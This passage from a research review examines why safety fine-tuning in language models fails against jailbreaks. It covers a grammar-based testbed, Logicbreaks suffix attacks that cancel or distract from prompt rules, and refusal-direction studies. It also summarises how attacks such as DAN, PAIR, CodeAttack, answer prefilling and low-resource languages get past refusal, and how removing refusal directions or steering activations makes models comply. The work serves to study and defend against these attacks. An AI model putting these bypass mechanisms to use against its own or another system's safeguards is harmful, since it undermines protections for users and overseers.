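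Work on larger models gives a reason not to call the directions of ΔW "safety directions". Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models for safety, then trained them further on either maths problems or harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update that lay along the main directions of the safety update. As a control, they did the same with random directions that retained an equal share of the new update. The main directions of the safety update preserved more of the improvement in maths than the random ones did, but also more of the increase in harmful answers. These directions strongly influenced behaviour in general, both useful and harmful.

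This doesn't conflict with the testbed result, which is about which inputs activate an update, not whether later training can use the same directions for something else. Researchers could use the testbed to study that too, by teaching a safety-trained model a new, harmless relabelling and measuring how much of the new update falls along the main directions of ΔW.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

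Local Lipschitzness describes the behaviour of the whole network. Let f(x) be the largest logit at the position that predicts the first answer token, where a logit is the raw score of a token before the network converts scores into probabilities. Jain and colleagues define the local Lipschitzness at an input x as

Lip(x) = ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖,

the length of the gradient of f with respect to the input vectors. If it is 2, a change of length 0.01 in the most effective direction raises the largest logit by about 0.02. (The paper writes "argmax" in the definition of f, but that would be the identity of the top token, which has no useful gradient.)

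The researchers wanted to compare safe and unsafe inputs, so they computed the gradient of the full network for each sample and plotted the values as histograms. A single weight matrix would not allow this comparison, because its Lipschitz constant is its largest singular value, which is the same for every input. For W in the small example, that value is 3.

Safety fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity for unsafe inputs and raised it for safe ones. The decrease was largest for DPO and unlearning. Jain and colleagues attribute the decrease to the lack of variety in refusals: if the correct response is always a null token, its logit need not depend much on the details of the text. They do not give a similar explanation for the increase on safe inputs. The score of a real answer may now depend on both which token is correct and whether the instruction is safe enough to answer.

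The researchers also expect lower sensitivity to make attacks harder, but this does not follow from the largest logit alone. To turn a refusal into an answer, an attacker has to raise another token's logit above the null token's. The input change this requires depends on the null token's lead over the next-highest logit and on how fast that lead shrinks. If the lead is 6 and shrinks by 2 per unit of change, the attacker needs a change of about 3. If the lead is 1 and shrinks by 0.5 per unit, a change of about 2 is enough, so the less sensitive model is easier to break in this case. Measuring both the size and the gradient of the lead would give a more direct estimate of robustness.

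The measure also covers only tiny changes to the vectors of an existing input. The jailbreaks replace whole tokens or draw the text from a different node, which may move the input a long way. Low sensitivity around a familiar unsafe instruction therefore does not guarantee that the network will refuse an unfamiliar one.

### Moving the weights along the update

So far, all the measurements describe what accompanies a refusal. To find out what ΔW causes, Jain and colleagues built new models with the weights

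W(α) = W + α ΔW

for ten values of α between 0 and 1.5. At α = 0 the model is the one from before safety fine-tuning, and at α = 1 it is the safety-trained model. Values in between apply only part of the update, and values above 1 exaggerate it. None of these models needs any further training.

If ΔW acts mainly on unsafe inputs, changing α should affect refusals and leave safe answers mostly intact. As predicted, when α rose well beyond 1, the SSFT model became more resistant to jailbreaks and kept nearly all of its accuracy on safe instructions. DPO and unlearning did not show this pattern, possibly in part because SSFT started with the highest full-answer scores on unsafe instructions and so had more room to improve. Jain and colleagues suggest that extrapolation could make weakly trained models safer without more data and computation.

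As α increased, the clusters moved further apart, the Fisher criterion rose, and the variance of the unsafe activations became more concentrated in one direction. Sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. The angle between the old and new activations of unsafe inputs grew roughly in proportion to α.

The models in each series differ only in α, so the update causes the changes between them. This causal evidence applies to ΔW as a whole and does not show that the clusters cause the refusals, or that the position of ΔW in the left null space matters. The update could produce refusals through a separate mechanism and the clusters as a by-product, and both would still grow with α. The results on clustering, position, input directions and sensitivity remain correlational evidence about refusal.

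Comparing ΔW with random updates of the same size would also help show whether it is selective. Altaf added a random update of the same size as a real one to a language model and reduced its accuracy on school maths problems from 60% to 5%. If random updates damaged safe answers in the testbed just as badly, the accuracy that SSFT preserves would be stronger evidence that ΔW is selective than if they did little harm.

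Testing the role of the left null space directly would require splitting the update. Let P be the projection onto the output directions that the old weights can produce. Then

ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW,

where I leaves every vector unchanged. In the small example, PΔW contains only the weight 0.3 and (I − P)ΔW only the weight 0.4. A researcher could add one part at a time to the instruction-tuned model, scaled to the same size, and count the refusals. If only (I − P)ΔW produced them, the new output directions would matter. If PΔW worked as well, the position would be incidental. Random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, like those that Ponkshe and colleagues used, would show how much of the effect comes from removing part of any update.

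Copying activations from one run to another could show whether the added component is enough to trigger a refusal. Bruijns and colleagues used this technique to trace refusals in their small networks. In the 2024 testbed, a researcher could take ΔWa from a run on an unsafe instruction and add it at the same point in a run on a safe one. If the model then output null tokens, the component would be sufficient for refusal. Removing it from the unsafe run would show whether the model can refuse without it.

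### Combining updates from different methods

Jain and colleagues also moved the weights from one safety-trained model to another, and added the update from one method to a model trained with a different one. All the models started from the same instruction-tuned weights W, so each experiment amounts to adding some mixture of updates to W. With ΔW_A and ΔW_B for the updates of two methods, the mixtures are:

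| Experiment | Added to W |
|---|---|
| Moving along one update | α ΔW_A |
| Moving between two models | (1 − α) ΔW_A + α ΔW_B |
| Transferring an update | ΔW_A + α ΔW_B |

Moving from SSFT to unlearning gradually reduced jailbreak success, while accuracy on safe instructions stayed high throughout. The researchers infer that the models lie in the same loss basin, a region of weight space that one can cross without passing through models that perform poorly. This is not very surprising, because the models share a starting point and the low learning rates kept them close to it. Networks trained from different random starting points often do not share a basin.

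Adding the unlearning update to the SSFT model also made it more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its safe answers. But scaling up the SSFT model's own update improved it too, so the benefit may come partly from the larger total update. Comparing the transfer with a scaled-up SSFT update of the same total size would show whether unlearning itself contributes anything.

Different training methods can update a model in different directions. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares updates from several methods for training models to reason, using the ten strongest output directions in each of 144 attention modules. The smallest angle between the directions of supervised fine-tuning and those of DPO was typically 54.6°, compared with only 6.7° between supervised fine-tuning and the method most similar to it. The largest angle for DPO was typically 90°, but this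 figure is less informative than the comparison between methods because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. The strongest input directions of DPO and the other methods were more alike, with a similarity of 0.66 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical.

If the same holds for refusals, the SSFT and DPO updates may respond to similar features of an unsafe instruction but produce outputs in different directions. Adding the DPO update to an SSFT model would then give it a second, partly independent signal for refusing, while scaling up the SSFT update would only strengthen the existing signal. Measuring the angles between the updates of the six models in the 2024 testbed would show which of these descriptions fits.

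## Explaining why the attacks get through

Jain and colleagues argue that their attacks succeed because the attacked inputs produce activations so close to those of safe inputs that the safety update ΔW has almost no effect, and the network responds much as it would have before safety fine-tuning. To test this, they repeated their refusal measurements with attacked inputs in place of ordinary unsafe ones.

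### Attacked inputs inside the network

In the safety-trained models, attacked inputs lie closer to the safe cluster than ordinary unsafe inputs do, and the gap shrinks as the attacks get stronger. JB-CO-Text and JB-MisGen, which succeed most often, lie closer to the safe cluster than JB-CO-Task does. K-means also separated safe inputs from attacked ones poorly.

The distance between the clusters also correlates with behaviour. In the later blocks of the safety-trained models, a larger distance from the safe mean was associated with fewer full answers. The instruction-tuned model showed no such correlation, but it answers nearly every instruction, so its accuracy hardly varies enough to show one.

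The match is less complete for local Lipschitzness, the sensitivity of the largest logit to small changes in the input. The histogram for attacked inputs shifts from the unsafe histogram towards the safe one but does not fully overlap with it.

The most direct evidence is that attacked inputs, unlike ordinary unsafe inputs, align only weakly with the input directions of ΔW. For JB-CO-Text, the values are essentially the same as for safe inputs. The researchers also turned a randomly chosen unsafe instruction into jailbreaks and compared the length of ΔWa for each version. It was greater for the original instruction than for any of the jailbreaks. This comparison is cleaner than one between unrelated inputs because all the versions come from the same instruction, but each plot shows only a single sample.

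Soft prompts allow a finer comparison because their strength varies over ten levels, from one vector to ten. As the number of vectors rose, the attacked inputs moved slowly towards the safe cluster, and their sensitivity histogram moved the same way. The angle between their activations before and after safety fine-tuning also shrank, which suggests that ΔW was changing them less.

Each position in a GPT attends only to itself and earlier positions, so vectors added after the text cannot affect the text's activations. Any effect of the attack must therefore appear at a later position, which shifts as the attacker adds vectors. This complicates the trend, because some of it may come from the extra positions alone. Adding the same number of random vectors would show how much of it does.

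### What follows from the answer alone

These results may be weaker evidence about the cause of the failure than they seem. The following objection is an inference from the study's design, not a published finding.

Every refusal in the testbed consists of null tokens. Jain and colleagues state that they analyse only successful attacks, so the network produces a real answer both for these attacks and for the safe inputs they are compared with. Because the last layers prepare the next token, their activations should look similar in these two groups and different for refused inputs, regardless of what allowed the attacks to succeed.

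In the toy language, the attack "K G" on the text "p s r p" succeeds if the model answers "p q s p". Suppose the network detected that this instruction was unsafe in its third block, but another component switched the refusal off in the fourth. The fifth and sixth blocks would still have to make "p" the most probable next token, just as they would for a safe instruction whose answer begins with "p". A researcher looking only at those blocks would wrongly conclude that the network had classified the attack as safe.

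The same problem affects the sensitivity result. The largest logit belongs to the null token when the model refuses an input and to a text token when it answers. A successful attack therefore changes which logit the researchers are measuring, so some movement towards the safe histogram is expected, but this does not explain why the histograms do not merge.

One possible reason is that the analysis included failed attacks. The main text of the paper restricts the analysis to successful ones, but the appendix says that the researchers used all 1,000 samples in each test set. If they did, the selection problem becomes milder, but a different one takes its place. Suppose a share s of the attacked inputs gets an answer and looks exactly like safe inputs, while the rest get a refusal and look exactly like unsafe ones. The average of τ, which is positive near the safe cluster and negative near the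 unsafe one, is then

s · τ_safe + (1 − s) · τ_unsafe.

If successful attacks average +4, like safe inputs, and failed ones average −4, like unsafe inputs, then an attack that succeeds 30% of the time averages −1.6, and one that succeeds 97% of the time averages about +3.8. The gap to the safe cluster shrinks smoothly as the attack gets stronger, even though no single input has moved part of the way. Plotting τ separately for successful and failed attacks would show whether inputs move partway or only the successful ones move, all the way to the safe cluster.

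### How much the evidence recovers

The best reply to this objection is that the input-side measurements compare ΔW with the vector a that enters the layer, before the layer acts on it. If a refused instruction triggers ΔW in the fifth block and an attacked version does not, the attack had already changed a by that point. This rules out one alternative, in which ΔW adds its usual signal in the last two blocks and a later component cancels it.

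But four earlier blocks and the fifth block's attention produce the vector that enters the fifth block's MLP. The network may already have computed its answer by then. The input-side results therefore indicate that the failure occurs before the last MLP layers, but they don't identify it.

Earlier layers would be more informative, since their activations depend less on the next token. Jain and colleagues plot the clusters for every block, but the separation is strongest in the deeper ones. Where ordinary unsafe inputs hardly differ from safe ones, an attack has little separation to remove. The most useful block to examine is therefore the first in which refused instructions are clearly separated from safe ones. If attacked inputs already resemble safe ones there, it becomes more likely that the network failed to recognise them as unsafe. If they resemble unsafe inputs there and safe ones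 later, the network recognised them but lost the refusal afterwards.

The trend from one to ten soft prompts is also stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups. If the analysis covers only successful attacks, a simple switch between answering and refusing would not produce a gradual shift. But a stronger attack may also make the network more confident in its answer, and the late activations could reflect that confidence. This is a particular concern with soft prompts because the attacker chooses them to make the real answer more probable.

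The evidence supports fairly well the conclusion that, in the late MLP layers, the update that accompanies refusal (ΔW) barely responds to successful attacks. Jain and colleagues say much the same in their conference slides, writing that ΔW "is not able to generalize to them". The stronger claim, that attacks succeed because their activations resemble those of safe inputs, remains a plausible hypothesis, because the similar activations may cause the model to answer or may simply be part of producing the answer.

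### Restoring the suspected cause

To test the stronger claim, a researcher would have to change the suspected cause in an attacked input and see whether the refusal returns. The closest experiment in the study scales up ΔW, which made the SSFT model more resistant to jailbreaks but did not help DPO or unlearning in the same way. If an input has no component along the input directions of ΔW, then αΔWa is zero however large α becomes. The improvement for SSFT therefore suggests that some of its attacked inputs still trigger the update weakly, while the lack of a similar improvement for DPO and unlearning is compatible with attacks that do not trigger it at all. But scaling changes the model for every input, and it does not restore the component that the attacked input supposedly lacks.

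A more direct experiment would run the model on a refused instruction, such as "F G", and record how far the vector a extends along v, the strongest input direction of ΔW. Call this value c. The researcher would then run the attack "K G" on the same text and replace its vector a with

a + (c − v·a) v,

which has the same extent along v as in the refused run and is otherwise unchanged. If the model now outputs null tokens, the missing component accounts for the last step of the failure. An equally large change in a random direction would serve as a control.

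Even a positive result would not fully solve the selection problem, because the direction v might control refusal in general. Adding v could then make the model refuse any instruction, including safe ones, and its absence during an attack would show little more than that the model did not refuse. The researcher would still need to find out why v was absent.

JB-MisGen suits this method well because the attack and the refused instruction differ in only one token. The researcher could take the internal state at the position of F and copy it into the run with K, after each block in turn. Copying it before the first block turns K into F, so the refusal must return. Copying it later works only if the relevant information from K has not yet passed to the other positions. The last block at which copying restores the refusal would show how deep in the network the token's own state still matters.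 Repeating this with the states at the text positions would show whether the attack also changes how the model processes the text.

### Rules that lose attention

In *Logicbreaks*, Xue, Khare and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, which centres on attention instead of the MLP layers. They use a synthetic setting without a grammar, in which models have to follow rules stated in the prompt.

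The rules come from propositional Horn logic, in which every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". The running example is crafting in the video game Minecraft. A player starts with a sheep and a log and has four recipes: a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. The first step adds wool and a stick to the known items, the second adds string, and the third adds the fishing rod. This procedure, called forward chaining, gives the researchers a correct answer to compare with the model's at every step.

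A model follows the rules exactly if it never drops a known fact, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and adds no fact that the rules do not support. Xue and colleagues prove that a sequence of steps has these three properties if and only if forward chaining produces it. Any sequence that departs from the rules therefore lacks at least one of these properties.

They also prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this procedure, up to a maximum input length fixed in advance. With n possible facts, it needs vectors of only 2n numbers. The construction represents the known facts and the conditions of a rule as lists of zeros and ones, s and α. The product (s − 1)·α is zero if all the conditions hold and negative otherwise. With the facts in the order sheep, wool, string, log, a player who starts with a sheep and a log has s = (1, 0, 0, 1), so s − 1 =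 (0, −1, −1, 0). The recipe for wool, with α = (1, 0, 0, 0), gives 0 and therefore applies, while the recipe for string, with α = (0, 1, 0, 0), gives −1 and does not.

Multiplying these products by a large number makes the attention head divide its attention among the applicable rules and give almost none to the rest. The head adds up the conclusions of those rules, and the feedforward layer rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

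The weakness lies in the addition. An attacker can append a fake rule with the same conditions as a real one and the negative of its conclusion, so that the two cancel. Xue and colleagues prove that suitable suffixes exist for all three kinds of failure. They then tested hand-built suffixes, and suffixes found by optimisation, on small one-layer models that had learned the task from data:

| Failure | What the hand-built suffix adds | Hand-built suffix on trained models | Success of optimised suffixes |
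|---|---|---|---|
| The model forgets a fact | A large negative copy of the fact | Works when repeated | 99–100% |
| The model ignores a rule | A fake rule with the opposite conclusion | Works when repeated | 100% |
| The model reaches an arbitrary state | Large positive and negative values for that state | Fails | 57–77% |

The trained models needed repeated suffixes because they contain layer normalisation, which shrinks very large values.

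The optimised suffixes that made a model ignore a rule also reduced the attention on that rule, from 0.25–0.29 to 0.13–0.18. A further theorem shows how this can happen. Under a mild condition on the attention weights, an attacker can construct a fake rule that scores higher than the real one. Because attention at each position adds up to 1, the real rule loses part of its share. DebugML, the group's blog, describes rule suppression as a distraction of this kind, but the hand-built attack in the paper works by cancellation, which does not depend on taking attention away from the rule.

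### Attention in larger models

Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 models that they had fine-tuned on crafting recipes. They used an existing search method to find suffixes made of ordinary tokens. Suffixes meant to suppress a rule produced exactly the expected output in 11% to 29% of cases. When they succeeded, attention on the rule fell sharply, from 0.97 to 0.08 in one middle layer of the model trained on the longest chains of recipes.

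For Llama-2 and Llama-3, the researchers wrote 15 prompts with harmless rules to keep safety training from affecting the results. The search method failed on four of the five prompts tested, but a short hand-written override worked on all 15. The override also lowered attention to the rule in many layers.

The objection to the grammar study also applies here. The attention figures for GPT-2 come from 100 successful attacks, and each is the highest value reached while the model writes its answer. A model that never writes the step belonging to a rule would be expected to attend less to that rule, regardless of why it left the step out. Xue and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the final set of facts from the model's internal state. Under attack, the probes tended to recover the attacker's target instead of the correct facts. However, they read the state after the model had finished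 reasoning. The researchers call the link between their theory and large models "only correlational".

The researchers ran one test that changed the attack itself. The suffixes that forced an absurd conclusion often contained words from that conclusion, as the theory predicts. When they replaced these words with "and", the success rate fell from 100% to between 2% and 10%. The words therefore matter to the attack, but the test does not show that they work through attention.

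Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, came closer to the experiment missing from the grammar study. They used the same kind of small trained model and the same suffixes, but added a constant B to the attention scores of the rules. This multiplies each rule's weight by eᴮ before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The reasoning, which Wong gives in *How Jailbreaking 1-Layer Transformers Taught us how to Steer LLMs*, is that attackers can make a model break rules by manipulating its attention, so developers might be able to enforce rules the same way.

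The theory predicts how much stronger an attack must become. If m of the given rules and k competing ones apply at a certain step, the required strength grows by a factor of roughly

(m eᴮ + k) / (m + k).

With one given rule, three competing rules and B = 2.5, the factor is (12.2 + 3) / 4, or about 3.8. In the experiment, a larger B meant the attacker had to repeat the suffix more often to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule. Accuracy on inputs without an attack fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at B = 2.5.

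This is causal evidence that attention to the rules affects how hard they are to override. It does not prove that the attacks work by drawing attention away, because extra attention to a real rule would also help against a fake rule that cancels it. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could run the attack while holding attention to the real rule at its value from the run without an attack. If the rule still failed, cancellation would be the better explanation.

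### Whether the accounts conflict

In *Logicbreaks*, the rule is part of the prompt, so the model can attend to it or not, whereas in the 2024 grammar testbed, safety fine-tuning stores the rule in the weights and the input doesn't state it. *Logicbreaks* explicitly excludes rules learned during safety training, so its results do not contradict the testbed's.

Each study also examined the part of the model where its own explanation locates the failure. In the Horn-logic construction, the feedforward layer does little except rounding, so the construction has no counterpart to an MLP layer that learns to detect unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues analysed only MLP layers, so they could not have directly found a failure in attention. The attention matrices hold about a third of the weights in the testbed model's blocks, and safety fine-tuning may have changed them too.

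The accounts could describe successive steps of one failure. To recognise an unsafe instruction, the model has to use attention to bring information about the task tokens and the text to the position that predicts the first answer token. If an attack disrupts this, the vector entering the MLP layer may lack the component that triggers ΔW. The grammar study would then have measured the consequence of a failure that began in attention.

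Competition for attention explains some of the attacks better than others. Soft prompts add as many as ten positions that compete for attention, much like the suffixes in *Logicbreaks*. JB-CO-Text mixes safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant text, so each kind may receive only part of the attention. JB-MisGen replaces one task token without adding any, so competition is a less natural explanation. The model may attend to the unfamiliar token as usual, but safety fine-tuning may not have trained it to refuse that token.

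A researcher could test whether lost attention helps the attacks succeed by adding a constant to the attention scores of the task tokens in the 2024 testbed, as Guardieiro and colleagues did for rules. If the attacked input then aligned with ΔW again and the model refused, lost attention would be part of the cause. The boost should have little effect on JB-MisGen if the problem is the token itself. The researcher would also need to apply the boost to safe instructions as a control, because a boost that made the model refuse everything would not explain why the attack works.

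## Checking the findings against instruction-tuned models

Jain and colleagues repeated some of their measurements on two open models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For each, they compared the base model, which has only been pre-trained, with the chat model, which Meta also trained to follow instructions and refuse unsafe ones. They did not examine Llama's internals during a jailbreak, so the evidence on whether their explanation of successful attacks holds for real models comes from other groups.

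### The Llama experiments

The prompts imitate the artificial language by pairing a verb with an object. Safe pairs include "design" with "cycle" and "teach" with "French", and unsafe ones include "steal" with "money" and "poison" with "environment". Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, and evaluated the models on a subset of 100. Their checks cover about half of the testbed's findings:

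| Finding in the testbed | Models checked |
|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe inputs form separate clusters | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B |
| The clusters move apart as α grows | Llama-2 7B |
| The update's output directions lie mostly in the left null space | Llama-2 7B |
| Activations change more for unsafe inputs than for safe ones | Llama-2 7B |
| The update acts mainly on unsafe inputs | none |
| Sensitivity falls for unsafe inputs and rises for safe ones | none |
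| Attacked inputs resemble safe ones | none |

The clusters appeared in the chat models but not in the base models. As the researchers moved Llama-2's weights in steps from the base model towards the chat model and beyond, the clusters separated gradually, as they had in the testbed.

The safe and unsafe prompts use different words. Few safe requests contain "hijack" or "poison", so a network could separate the two sets by vocabulary alone. But the base models read exactly the same words and did not form the clusters, so something in the later training must have created the separation. A chat model may still have learned to react to alarming verbs instead of combining verb and object, which the testbed was designed to require. In the ten sample pairs that Jain and colleagues print, only "design" appears in both safe and unsafe prompts. A fairer set would use every verb and every object in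 both kinds of prompt.

The chat models, unlike the base models, have also been trained to refuse. The clusters may therefore reflect the refusal a chat model is about to write rather than recognition that the request is harmful. Comparing the chat models with the base models cannot show which explanation is right.

The null-space result is harder to interpret than in the testbed. Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama-2 7B from those of its chat version and found that most output directions of the difference lay largely in the left null space of the base weights. Chance again accounts for much of this. The first MLP layer of Llama-2 7B expands 4,096 numbers to 11,008, so the left null space has at least 6,912 dimensions. A random direction would have about 63% of its squared length in that space, which corresponds to a sine of 0.79. A control model fine-tuned without refusals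 made the result informative in the testbed, but the researchers describe no such control for Llama.

Meta did not release a Llama-2 model with instruction tuning alone, so the difference between the base and chat weights mixes the effects of instruction tuning and safety training. Its position in the left null space could come entirely from learning to answer like an assistant. Researchers could instruction-tune the base model on data without refusals, save a copy, and then add safety training. ΔW would then have the same meaning as in the testbed, although the resulting model would not be Meta's chat model.

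The comparison of activations is somewhat less affected by this problem. Activations for unsafe prompts moved further from their base-model positions than those for safe prompts, and the gap widened with depth. Both groups passed through the same two sets of weights, so instruction tuning alone could produce this result only if it affected unsafe prompts more strongly. However, the last blocks also prepare the first words of the answer, and a refusal probably differs more from what the base model would have written than an ordinary answer does.

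For jailbreaks, Jain and colleagues offer only illustrations. They used a public website to try each type of attack on Llama-2 70B chat, a model ten times as large as the one they had analysed. It refused a direct request for something dangerous, but complied when the request was paired with a harmless one or written in Kannada, an Indian language. These examples show that attacks resembling those in the testbed can work on a chat model. They provide no information about activations or weights, and one conversation per attack is too little to estimate success rates.

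### One refusal direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied a range of open chat models. They took the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer block reads and adds to, and subtracted its average over harmless instructions from its average over harmful ones. Adding the resulting direction to the residual stream made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them answer harmful ones.

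Arditi and colleagues measured how far apart the safe and unsafe groups of activations are, while the testbed result, in which one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance of unsafe activations, describes the spread within the unsafe group. The direction along which a group varies most need not be the one that separates it from the other group. The testbed experiment closest to the work of Arditi and colleagues scales ΔW up and down, and Jain and colleagues call the two sets of results similar in spirit.

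Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether their direction represented refusal or something else, such as "harm" or "danger". In the slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues raise the same question about clusters. Researchers usually compare harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmless ones that it accepts, so either harmfulness or refusal could separate the clusters. Zhao and colleagues identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction can lead it to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model treats the instruction as harmful.

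In the testbed, "unsafe" means only that the correct output is a row of null tokens, so the testbed cannot distinguish harmfulness from refusal. Adding one task token for outputting the safety label would change this. The model would then need the label for a purpose other than refusing, and a jailbroken model could answer an instruction while still labelling it unsafe.

Later work also challenged the idea that there is only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for directions where adding more of the direction makes refusal steadily more likely, and removing it makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, without disturbing its answers to harmless ones. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5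 and Llama-3 families.

The search produced directions with fewer side effects than the difference of averages. Gemma 2 2B normally scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. Removing the difference of averages lowered the score to 47.8, while removing the learned direction lowered it only to 51.4. The difference of averages apparently carried information unrelated to refusal.

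Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They found multidimensional cones in which any sum of the basis directions with non-negative weights also controls refusal. If b₁ and b₂ are two basis directions of such a cone, 2b₁ + b₂ should control refusal too, but b₁ − b₂ might not. Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other because later layers mix them, so the researchers tested whether intervening on one direction left the other unaffected throughout the network. Several refusal directions passed this stricter test.

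Refusal can have several directions and still respond readily to one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of prompts that models decline, from hate speech to requests with missing information. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that do not. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions, 0.5 means an angle of 60° and 0 means a right angle.

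Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. Increasing a direction's strength made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, at similar rates for every category. The refusals differed in style, with the model citing a policy, asking for clarification or deflecting. Removing directions had less uniform effects. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds mostly disappeared, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

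These results suggest a weakness in the testbed. Its model is trained to refuse for only one reason and in only one way, so little in its training would produce the variety that Joad and colleagues found. The unsafe cluster may be stretched because there is only one null token. Training with several null tokens, each for a different kind of forbidden instruction, would be an easy way to test this.

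### Do attacked prompts look safe inside real models?

In the testbed account, attacked inputs resemble safe ones so closely that they do not trigger the refusal mechanism. Early studies of chat models partly support this. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), by Ball and colleagues, measured how strongly activations aligned with a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction. In most models, successful jailbreaks significantly weakened this alignment, most of all in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B. But the size of the reduction did not predict success. Distractors and poems weakened the alignment most but were not the most successful attacks, whereas in the testbed the stronger attacks lay closer to the safe cluster.

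*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that alignment with the refusal direction falls markedly when models process jailbreak prompts, and concludes that jailbreaks inhibit the refusal mechanism. The objection to the testbed results also applies here, because any model about to comply should show a weaker refusal signal.

*HARC* (2026) gets further by measuring harmfulness and refusal separately while the model reads the prompt. Three well-known attacks gave three different patterns:

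| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a role-play prompt | intact | suppressed |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | negative | active |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a coding task | suppressed | suppressed |

Only CodeAttack fits the testbed's explanation, because its activations are close to those of benign prompts. Under DAN, the model detects the harm, but the refusal signal is missing. PAIR fits the explanation least well, because it succeeds even though the refusal signal is active.

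The signals also change once the answer begins. Under DAN and PAIR, both return strongly while the model is writing, apparently too late to change what it writes. This is another reason to compute the cluster measure τ only at the position before the first answer token.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides an even clearer exception. It studies an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's answer. Under this attack, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to refuse, but its activations still contained the information that the prompt was harmful, so the model did not process the attack as if it were safe. A monitor that read this information caught every attacked harmful prompt and raised no false alarms.

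The study also tested whether adding the harm direction back during the attack would restore refusal, which is similar to the experiment missing from the testbed. The best settings restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful prompts, but they also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of benign ones. Weaker settings did not avoid this problem, and stronger ones destroyed the output. The direction therefore seems to control refusal in general, as it might in the testbed.

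None of the testbed's own attacks supplies part of an answer. An attack that does would be simple to add. The program would place the first correctly relabelled token after an unsafe instruction and record whether the model continues relabelling or switches to null tokens.

The best real-world support for the testbed account comes from comparing refusal across languages. *Minionese* (2026) does this in Qwen, Aya and Llama models. Its counterpart in the testbed is JB-MisGen, the attack that uses a second name for a forbidden task. The paper measures the margin between harmful and harmless prompts along the main refusal direction, where a large margin means that the model separates them well.

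| Model | English | Other languages | Fourth-tier languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 9.7 | 5.3 | near zero |
| Aya | 6.1 | 3.8 | near zero |
| Llama | 2.8 | 0.75 | near zero |

For the languages in its fourth tier, the paper concludes that the failure occurs before the refusal mechanism, because the representation of harm has collapsed. Harmful prompts then look like harmless ones, as Jain and colleagues would predict. But the collapse could also come from the model's poor command of the language. A model that barely understands a language cannot represent the harm in a request, and it probably cannot give much useful help either. In JB-MisGen, the model has no such difficulty with the second name. To make the cases comparable, researchers would have to restrict the analysis to languages in which the model answers harmless questions competently.

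Together, the studies indicate that the testbed account describes only some attacks on some models. *TERM* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with some families of jailbreaks overlapping with benign prompts and others forming separate clusters. Its evidence consists of two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, and the paper treats them as qualitative.

### Shared features and unfamiliar ones

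If all jailbreaks worked by evading the same mechanism, a detector trained on some of them should recognise others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open models with three to eight billion parameters. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and collected 10,800 attempts, which probably include the 300 prompts without an attack, since 35 × 300 is 10,500. An automatic grader decided which attempts had succeeded. The researchers then trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

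When the training data included every attack method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the examples were successes. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left one out of training at a time. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as not safety-tuned. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

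Differences in success rates between attack methods could explain part of this result. On the Ministral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one more than 90%. A probe could therefore do well by identifying which method produced a prompt and predicting that method's usual outcome. It would then fail on a method it had never seen, even if every successful attack evaded refusal in the same way. Predicting success within a single method would avoid this shortcut.

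In the same study, Kirch and colleagues nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers by shifting activations in the directions suggested by their non-linear probes. Shifts the other way reduced the rate about as much as safety fine-tuning did. The test prompts were plain harmful requests without any attack, so the probes must have picked up something that influences compliance more generally, rather than only the attack method. Shifts based on linear probes had weaker effects. If an attack's success depends on curved or combined features, measures such as τ, which compares distances to two averages, may miss part of what distinguishes an attack.

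Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, suggest that successful attacks can also be described as inputs that are unfamiliar to the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct an activation from a few features drawn from a very large set. For layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the autoencoder represents each activation of 4,096 numbers with 65,536 possible features, most of them zero for any given token. An unusual input tends to need more features or to produce a larger reconstruction error.

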